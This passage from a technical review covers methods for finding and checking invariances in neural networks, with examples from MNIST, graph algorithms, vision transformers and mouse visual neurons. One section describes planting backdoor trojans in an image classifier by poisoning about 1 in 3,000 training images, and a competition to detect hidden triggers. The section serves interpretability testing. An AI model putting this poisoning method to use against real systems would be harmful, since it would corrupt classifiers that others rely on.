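On the images with changes of up to 0.3 that people had relabelled, a ResNet-18 without adversarial training agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at the same limit never did. These percentages come from few images, but in a series of networks trained with different limits, agreement with people also fell as the limit rose.

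The excess invariance also extended to changes larger than the training limit, where the networks were no longer robust. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 correctly classified only 6% of digits under ordinary attacks of size 0.3, yet it was still more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance-based examples of that size. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended one.

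These results seem to conflict with the finding that people recognise more metamers from adversarially trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the two kinds of test measure different things, because their examples stay close to the original and preserve only the predicted class, rather than a layer's activations. Adversarial training could therefore make layers preserve more of what people see while also making the network keep its answer when the right answer has changed.

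Limits on the size of a change also differ between data sets. A change of 0.4 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 can turn one digit into another, while ImageNet networks usually train with limits of a few grey levels out of 255. Tramèr and colleagues expect the trade-off to appear in photographs once networks can withstand larger changes. They cite evidence that changes of 25 grey levels can reliably mislead people who label CIFAR-10 images, and some CIFAR-10 defences already aim to withstand changes of 32.

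### Training against both kinds of error

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce both errors on MNIST. They generated 500 invariance-based examples with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and asked ten people to label them. They then tested each network on 100 images altered by ordinary attacks and on 100 hand-made invariance-based examples. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

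| Training | Ordinary digits | Ordinary attacks | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Adversarial | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Standard, then invariance-based examples with the algorithm's labels | 7.9 | 7.8 | 25.9 |
| Standard, then invariance-based examples with people's labels | 95.0 | 0.0 | 77.9 |
| Standard, then both kinds together with people's labels | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

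Training on the algorithm's labels ruined the network, which shows that the method depends heavily on a reliable oracle. Rauter and colleagues got the best compromise by training on both kinds of example. This reduced the trade-off, but the network still recognised fewer invariance-based examples than the standard one.

Other researchers have searched for large changes to an image that leave a network confident in its original, correct answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that an earlier ImageNet study found that images changed this way transferred between architectures much less often than ordinary adversarial examples. This suggests that many of the invariances are specific to individual networks. The changed images are invariance-based adversarial examples only if people see a different class in them.

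### Graph edits with a certified answer

An exact algorithm determines the right answer faster and more consistently than a panel of people. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, used the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the nodes of a graph at the lowest total weight. The network must label each edge as inside or outside the tree. If all weights differ, an edge is outside the tree exactly when it is the heaviest edge on some closed loop.

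Take a triangle whose edges AB, BC and AC have weights 2, 3 and 5. The tree contains AB and BC. Dong and Qin use three kinds of edit, which have these effects on the triangle:

- **Attachment by one edge:** join a new pair of nodes, D and E, to the triangle with a single edge from A to D. No new loop passes through the triangle, so its three labels provably stay the same.
- **Attachment by two edges:** let DE have weight 1, and join A to D with weight 0.5 and C to E with weight 0.6. The loop A–D–E–C–B–A now exists, and BC is its heaviest edge, so BC leaves the tree.
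- **Weight edit:** attach nothing, but lower AC from 5 to 1. AC enters the tree and BC leaves it.

The first edit tests whether a network ignores what it should, and the other two are controls that change the right answer to test whether the network still responds. A network that ignored every attached subgraph would pass the first test perfectly and remain accurate on unedited graphs, but it would fail the two-edge test.

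Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer on graphs of 16 nodes. They also trained some versions on copies of these graphs with a subgraph attached by one edge. For these versions, they used the correct labels for the copies, a penalty for changing the predictions on the original edges, or both. For another version, they rewarded similar internal representations instead. None of the attachments used in training changed the correct answer.

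The table shows averages over three training runs, with 16-node subgraphs attached to 16-node graphs. An error is any changed prediction on an original edge after a one-edge attachment. A response is a changed prediction on an edge whose correct label has changed.

| Training | Errors after one-edge attachment | Responses to two-edge attachment | Responses to weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
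| Labels for attached copies | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Labels and strong penalty | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Strong penalty only | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Similar representations, weak penalty | 2.02% | 79.0% | 99.5% |

Accuracy on unedited graphs barely changed. Someone who used only the weight edit as a control would conclude that training had improved the network without making it worse elsewhere. But the two-edge attachments show that the network had become less responsive to attachments in general, including those that change the answer. When it solved the original graph correctly but failed to respond to the attachment, it kept the one edge that no longer belonged in the tree.

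The loss of responses was also consistent. Dong and Qin compared each specially trained network with a standard one on the same 1,000 two-edge attachments. In 179 to 354 cases, the standard network responded and the specially trained one did not, while the reverse happened in only 6 to 16.

The two controls differ in other ways besides whether they attach something. The two-edge attachments use unusually light connecting edges, and Dong and Qin kept only the attachments that changed a label. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of control can reverse the conclusion, but not which difference between the controls is responsible. It also used synthetic graphs from a single generator. On graphs of 64 nodes, special training lowered accuracy and both kinds of response, so its downside was visible without a matching control.

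Dong and Qin then checked whether the task itself forces a network to trade one kind of error for the other. They split each graph into blocks, pieces that stay connected when any single node is removed, and ran the standard network on each block separately without changing its weights. A one-edge attachment adds new blocks but doesn't change the old ones, so it can't affect their labels. Splitting the graphs removed every error after one-edge attachments, and the network still responded to 98.1% of two-edge attachments and 99.5% of weight edits.

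The same procedure also eliminated the specially trained networks' errors after one-edge attachments, but it did not restore most of the response they had lost in training. In the network trained with labels and a strong penalty, responses to two-edge attachments rose from 68.9% to 73.4%, still far below the standard network's level.

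## Checking a recovered invariance against known behaviour

Dong and Qin could tell a useful invariance from a harmful one because an exact algorithm gave the right label for every edge. Known answers can also expose faults in a search. If a network is designed to ignore certain changes, a good search should find those changes and report none that affect the network's output.

### Whether the activations really match

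A metamer search returns an image even when it fails, so Feather and colleagues discarded any image that didn't meet their criteria before they tested people. They used three measures to compare its activations with those of the reference:

- **Spearman correlation** compares the rank order of the activations.
- **Squared Pearson correlation** measures how closely one set of activations follows a straight-line function of the other.
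- **Signal-to-noise ratio** compares the size of the reference activations with the size of the error, in decibels.

The signal-to-noise ratio is 10 log₁₀(Σ*x*² / Σ(*x* − *y*)²), where *x* is the reference activations and *y* is the metamer's activations. A normalised distance of 0.1 corresponds to 20 decibels.

Each measure catches errors that another misses. If the reference activations are (1, 2, 3) and the metamer's are (2, 4, 6), both correlations are perfect, but the error is as large as the reference and the ratio is 0 decibels. If the activations are (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) respectively, the one large value dominates both the ratio, which is about 31 decibels, and the squared Pearson correlation, which is above 0.99, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.2.

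To decide what counts as a good match, Feather and colleagues computed the same measures for 1,000,000 random pairs of training images or sounds, which gave a null distribution of how well inputs match by chance. They kept a metamer only if it fell outside this distribution on all three measures. About one random pair of ImageNet photographs in 1,000 shares a class, so the million pairs should include about 1,000 from the same class. A metamer that they kept therefore matches its reference better than the photographs in any of those pairs match each other.

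This criterion rules out chance matches but doesn't set a fixed tolerance. In a layer where unrelated photographs have very different activations, a fairly loose match could still be closer than any match between those photographs, so the measured values also matter.

The network also had to assign the metamer and the reference to the same class. To apply this test to networks trained without labels, Feather and colleagues trained a classifier on top of them. Very few images passed the activation test but failed this one, as expected if later layers receive nearly the same activations.

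The recovered input's activations in layers before the matched one should usually differ from the reference's. If they match too, the search has probably rebuilt the reference and found no invariance.

### A transformer layer with a known answer

A good match shows that one image belongs to the pre-image, but not how much of the pre-image the search has missed. We can measure this in many vision transformers because we can calculate the invariances of their first layer. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied these invariances in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*.

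The first layer of the network ViT-base cuts an image into square patches and applies the same linear calculation to each one. With patches 32 pixels wide and three colour values per pixel, each patch has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. The layer turns these into 768 outputs, so at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 independent input directions have no effect on the outputs. These directions span the layer's null space, whose size Liu and colleagues computed for several pretrained networks.

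| Network | Patch width | Inputs per patch | Outputs per patch | Ignored directions per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny | 16 | 768 | 192 | 576 |
| ViT-small | 32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 |
| ViT-small | 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-base | 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-base | 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-large | 32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| ViT-large | 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

Subtracting the number of outputs from the number of inputs explains the number of ignored directions in every row except ViT-base with 16-pixel patches. That model's patch-embedding layer has as many outputs as inputs, so its two ignored directions come from the trained weights.

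Because the layer is linear, adding a change from its null space to any photograph, at any strength, leaves the layer's outputs and therefore the network's answer the same. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 2,304 null-space directions, so ViT-base with this patch size exactly ignores 49 × 2,304 = 112,896 directions, or 75% of the total.

An exact invariance can fail when the image format clips pixel values. For example, if a layer adds two inputs, raising the first by 0.2 and lowering the second by 0.2 doesn't change the sum. But if the first input is a pixel value of 0.9 and the format clips values at 1, it rises by only 0.1, and the sum falls by 0.1.

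We can also use the null space to predict where a metamer search should end. The gradient of the matching error has no component along any ignored direction, so plain gradient descent leaves that part of the starting image unchanged and changes only the rest. In the small layer, if the reference is (3, 1, 5) and the search starts at (0, 0, 0), it should raise the first two inputs equally and stop at (2, 2, 0). Any other end point means that the program has an error or that something else, such as a regulariser, is affecting the search.

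### Scores for missed and false invariances

There appears to be no standard score for comparing a search's results with a known null space, but two simple ones would serve. They treat each result as a change *δ*, the difference between the image found and the reference:

- **False share:** the fraction of *δ*'s squared length that lies outside the null space.
- **Missed share:** the fraction of the null space's dimensions that the recovered changes, taken together, do not cover.

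In the small layer, the null space has two dimensions. One raises the first input and lowers the second by equal amounts, and the other changes only the third. Suppose a search returns the single change (0.1, 0, 2). The part outside the null space is (0.05, 0.05, 0), whose squared length is 0.005 out of a total of 4.01, so the false share is about 0.1%. The missed share is about 50%, because the search found the dimension that changes the third input but missed the one that changes the first two.

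A low false share isn't enough by itself. The layer may be extremely sensitive to the small part outside the null space, so the change in output needs to be reported too. The score also applies only to the layer under test, because a later layer might ignore a change that the patch layer passes on.

One metamer reveals little of the layer's null space. A change to a single patch covers at most one of the 2,304 dimensions and misses over 99.9% of them. Every patch goes through the same layer, so one image can supply 49 changes, one per patch, but covering the whole null space would still take at least 48 metamers.

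A linear layer is an easy test case because its gradients don't depend on the image and its pre-images are flat. A search that fails on it is unlikely to do well elsewhere, but one that succeeds still needs harder tests.

### From the patch layer to the whole encoder

Liu and colleagues extended the idea to the encoder, the nonlinear layers that follow the patch layer. They looked for a single change *v* that they could add to the patch layer's outputs for any image without affecting the network's logits. This requirement is much stronger than the one for a metamer, which only needs to match one reference.

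If *u* stands for the patch layer's outputs and *f* for everything after it, the search minimises:

average of ‖*f*(*u* + *v*) − *f*(*u*)‖ − *λ* log ‖*v*‖

The logarithm stops the search from choosing no change, and a larger *λ* favours a longer *v*. The experiments used ViT-small and ViT-base with 32-pixel patches, with *v* learned from about 9,500 photographs of ten ImageNet classes and tested on about 4,000 others.

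For comparison, they shuffled the entries of *v*, which changes its direction but not its length. The learned changes had little effect on the network's answers for the new photographs, while the shuffled ones did considerable damage, so the network wasn't insensitive to every change of that size.

The comparison would be stronger with a second control that makes random changes with the usual spread in each entry of the patch layer's output. Some entries may normally vary much more than others, and shuffling can move a large number into an entry that normally varies little. The second control would avoid this.

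Liu and colleagues tested whether the learned changes behave like a true null space, in which any multiple or mixture of ignored changes is also ignored. They found 100 changes whose average effect on the output probabilities was within a tolerance of 0.033. Shrinking a change reduced its effect more than proportionally, and weighted averages of two changes stayed within the tolerance.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The effect was measured as a mean squared error, so in a linear network, halving a change would quarter its effect, and averaging two tolerable changes would always give another tolerable one. Even a linear network with no null space would pass both tests, so the comparison with shuffled changes is better evidence.

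### Networks with built-in symmetries

A designer can also build a chosen symmetry into a whole network. For example, averaging a classifier's outputs over an image and its rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees makes the result exactly invariant to those rotations, whatever the classifier has learned. We can then start a search from one of the four images and check whether it finds the other three.

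Otto, Zolman and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning*, give a general method for continuous symmetries such as rotation by any angle. They use the Lie derivative, which measures how fast a model's output departs from a symmetry as a transformation begins. It is linear in both the model and the transformation. Setting it to zero for a chosen transformation gives linear conditions that the model must satisfy. Solving the same equation for the transformations instead gives the symmetries of a given model, as in LieGG.

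A tester can therefore use these equations to build a symmetric network and know in advance some of the invariances the search should find. The search being tested should use a different method, because otherwise the test would do little more than solve the same equation twice.

The equations find only symmetries that can be reached from "no change" by a continuous series of transformations. The score *x*₁² + *x*₂⁴ stays the same when either input changes sign, but no rotation, scaling or shear preserves it everywhere. A search for linear generators would therefore find nothing, even though the sign-change symmetries are exact. A benchmark with both rotations and reflections would show that the method misses the reflections.

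Built-in symmetries mainly test for missed invariances. A trained network usually ignores many other changes, so finding one of those isn't an error. To check for false invariances, the tester has to run each result through the network.

### Planted triggers in an ImageNet classifier

Networks with planted faults come closer to the problem of finding an unknown shortcut. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used them to test interpretability tools in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a trained association between a chosen trigger and a wrong answer, and there were three kinds:

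- **Patch trojans** respond to a small picture pasted into the photograph. A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
- **Style trojans** respond to the texture of the whole image. Giving a photograph the look of elephant skin makes the network answer "ice cream".
- **Natural-feature trojans** respond to an object that was already in the scene. A fork makes the network answer "cicada", but only 30.8% of the time.

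Casper and colleagues planted the trojans by training the network for two more epochs with a few altered or relabelled images, about 1 in 3,000 for each patch or style trojan. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

They first gave 16 attribution tools images that already contained a patch trigger and compared the resulting maps with the trigger's true position. Most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Unlike the masking test on VGG16, this comparison had a known right answer.

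The next test covered methods that synthesise images without seeing any examples of the trigger. People looked at ten images from each method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They were right 49% of the time with the best method.

These trojans test whether a tool can find what a network responds to, but some also create an invariance. Half of the patch and style trojans work on any photograph. For example, when the smiley face is present, the network usually outputs "bullfrog" whatever the rest of the picture shows. An invariance search that starts from such an image should be able to replace the background but should keep the face. Nobody appears to have scored invariance searches this way. The spheres classifier, which ignored ten coordinates by construction, and the digits with an extra pixel that identified the class could serve as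 smaller tests.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of a competition that used the same network with four more triggers, which the organisers kept secret. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, and one of these, RFLA-Gen2, also set a new record on the original 12 trojans. By then, the methods had together helped people find all the patch and natural-feature triggers, but the style triggers remained hard to identify.

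One entry, Prototype Generation, synthesised varied images that excited the output unit for the target class. Maximising the unit's response tended to bring out the ordinary features of that class rather than the weaker trojan, and the entrants changed the objective, which only partly fixed the problem. An invariance search that optimises only for the largest change could similarly miss a smaller planted invariance.

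### Predicting the effect on new inputs

Finding a planted trigger shows that a method can work, but each new result still needs its own test. One test is to turn the result into a rule and apply it to inputs the search never used.

The circle example, with its score of *x*₁² + *x*₂², shows why the rule matters. A search from (3, 4) finds (−3, −4), which could be the result of adding (−6, −8) or of flipping both signs. Only a new input shows which explanation is right. Starting from (4, 3), adding (−6, −8) gives (−2, −5), which scores 29 instead of 25, while flipping both signs gives (−4, −3), which still scores 25.

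A change of length 10 in a random direction would raise the score of (4, 3) by 100 on average. The added change has the same length but an error of only 4, so it is far less harmful, even though it isn't a true invariance. Beating random changes is a low standard, so a claim of invariance should also meet a stated tolerance.

Comparing a recovered change with random ones is informative only at a size where the random ones do real damage, as Liu and colleagues' shuffled changes did. Most small random changes to a photograph have little effect, so a small recovered change could look harmless just because it is small.

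Cadena and colleagues tested whether some units in VGG-19 respond to a texture regardless of its position, as they seemed to. If so, any crop from a large piece of the texture should excite the unit. They optimised an image twice as wide as the unit's field of view so that its crops excited the unit strongly on average. For a fair number of the apparent texture units, random crops worked about as well as images optimised one at a time. No such texture could do this for units that needed a shape in a particular place.

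### From simulated cells to living neurons

Complex cells in the visual cortex are a standard test case because researchers know that they ignore the phase of a striped pattern. In the usual model, two filters respond to stripes a quarter of a cycle apart. For stripes with phase *φ*, their responses are proportional to cos *φ* and sin *φ*. The model adds the squares of these responses, and because cos²*φ* + sin²*φ* = 1, the total is the same at every phase. The equivalent patterns form a circle, so a complete search should return phases from all the way round it.

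Simple cells provide the opposite test. They respond to only one phase, so if a search returns varied phases for them, the invariance it has found is false. When Cadena and colleagues ran their search on a model simple cell, the search could not make the images more varied while keeping the response strong, although it had done so for their model complex cell.

Ding and colleagues checked their method in the same way on 120 simulated cells, 60 simple and 60 complex, and recovered the expected patterns. They then tested it on living mice, first showing each mouse 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons by calcium imaging, which makes active cells glow. Overnight, they trained a network to predict the responses and used it to synthesise images for chosen neurons. On the second day, they showed these images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons.

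For each neuron, Ding and colleagues compared the 20 varied images from the search with the best image, the one that should excite the neuron most. As controls, they used randomly changed versions of the best image and natural image patches that resembled it. Both kinds of control were closer to the best image in pixel distance than any of the 20 varied images, so the controls should have had an advantage if only closeness mattered.

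| Images shown to the living neurons | Average response |
|---|---|
| The 20 varied images | 75% of the response to the best image |
| Random changes to the best image | 55% of the response to the varied images |
| Natural patches close to the best image | 63% of the response to the varied images |
| Crops of one texture across the whole field of view | 31% of the response to the varied images |
| A fixed pattern in one part and texture crops in the other | 86% of the response to the varied images |

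The neurons clearly tolerated the predicted changes better than the smaller control changes. The last two rows compare competing rules. Applying the texture rule to the whole field of view failed, while applying it to only one part preserved most of the response. Ding and colleagues' description of a two-part invariance therefore correctly predicted how the neurons would respond to newly made images.

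The invariance was weaker in the animals than in the model, though. The average response was 75%, not the predicted 85%, and the difference was statistically significant over 500 neurons. In a separate test with 1,490 images, each shown 20 times, only 18.4% of the images produced responses significantly below 85%. The recordings were noisy, so the other images may also have fallen short of 85%. Ding and colleagues estimated that the typical response was between 64% and 73%.

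The mouse's eyesight might also be too poor to tell the varied images apart, in which case the invariance would arise in the eye rather than in the neuron. To test this, Ding and colleagues trained a classifier to use the activity of all the recorded neurons to identify which of two images the mouse was seeing. Its median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The visual cortex as a whole could therefore distinguish images to which the target neuron responded strongly.

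Most of these tests used neurons that the model had already identified as highly invariant. Ding and colleagues repeated the check with a random sample of the neurons whose responses the model predicted well, and the findings held for those too.

### What these checks cannot settle

A search may find no invariance because the optimisation failed. When Liu and colleagues first searched ViT-small and ViT-base for large changes that the encoder would tolerate, the optimiser had difficulty getting within the tolerance, even with extra training. The search didn't reach tolerable changes, although they existed. A change of zero is always within the tolerance, and so are very small changes, because the network's output varies continuously.

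Step size can also cause failures. When Feather and colleagues added regularisers to their metamer search, the images stayed unexpectedly close to grey, so they also tried an initial step 16 times as large. Failed searches, however many, cannot prove that a network is sensitive to every change of a given kind, although running it on a changed image can prove sensitivity to that one change. A failed search is more informative if the same method, with the same settings, has already recovered a planted invariance of similar size.

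Success on planted cases may not carry over to the invariances a network learns in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly, and warn that finding them is not a sufficient measure of a tool's value. In their report on the competition, they call the benchmark a basic sanity check.

The competition also offered help that real investigations lack. Both entries that identified all four secret triggers compared the altered network with an ordinary one, but someone who suspects a flaw in an ordinary network usually has no flawless copy to compare it with. The multiple-choice test also included the right answer among its options, and nobody can write such a list for an unknown invariance.

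Tests with human participants instead measure whether people agree with the network. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that a network that merely copies its input, the case Hénaff and Simoncelli raised, would pass their recognition test perfectly. Across their vision networks, agreement on metamers also had no significant correlation with accuracy on two sets of unusual or distorted images (*ρ* = −0.16 and −0.17), or with how well the networks predicted brain activity.

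People can also fail for reasons unrelated to the network, such as not paying attention. Feather and colleagues therefore included 16 trials that showed one of the answer icons itself. They kept only participants who got at least 15 of these right, which left 270 of the 341 people in the vision experiments.

Even careful observers can't tell by looking at an image whether its activations match those of the reference. A regulariser can produce a clear picture of a bear whose activations don't match. If someone added strong null-space noise to a faint photograph of a bear, without clipping any pixels, people would probably see only noise, but ViT-base would return exactly the same logits as for the original photograph.
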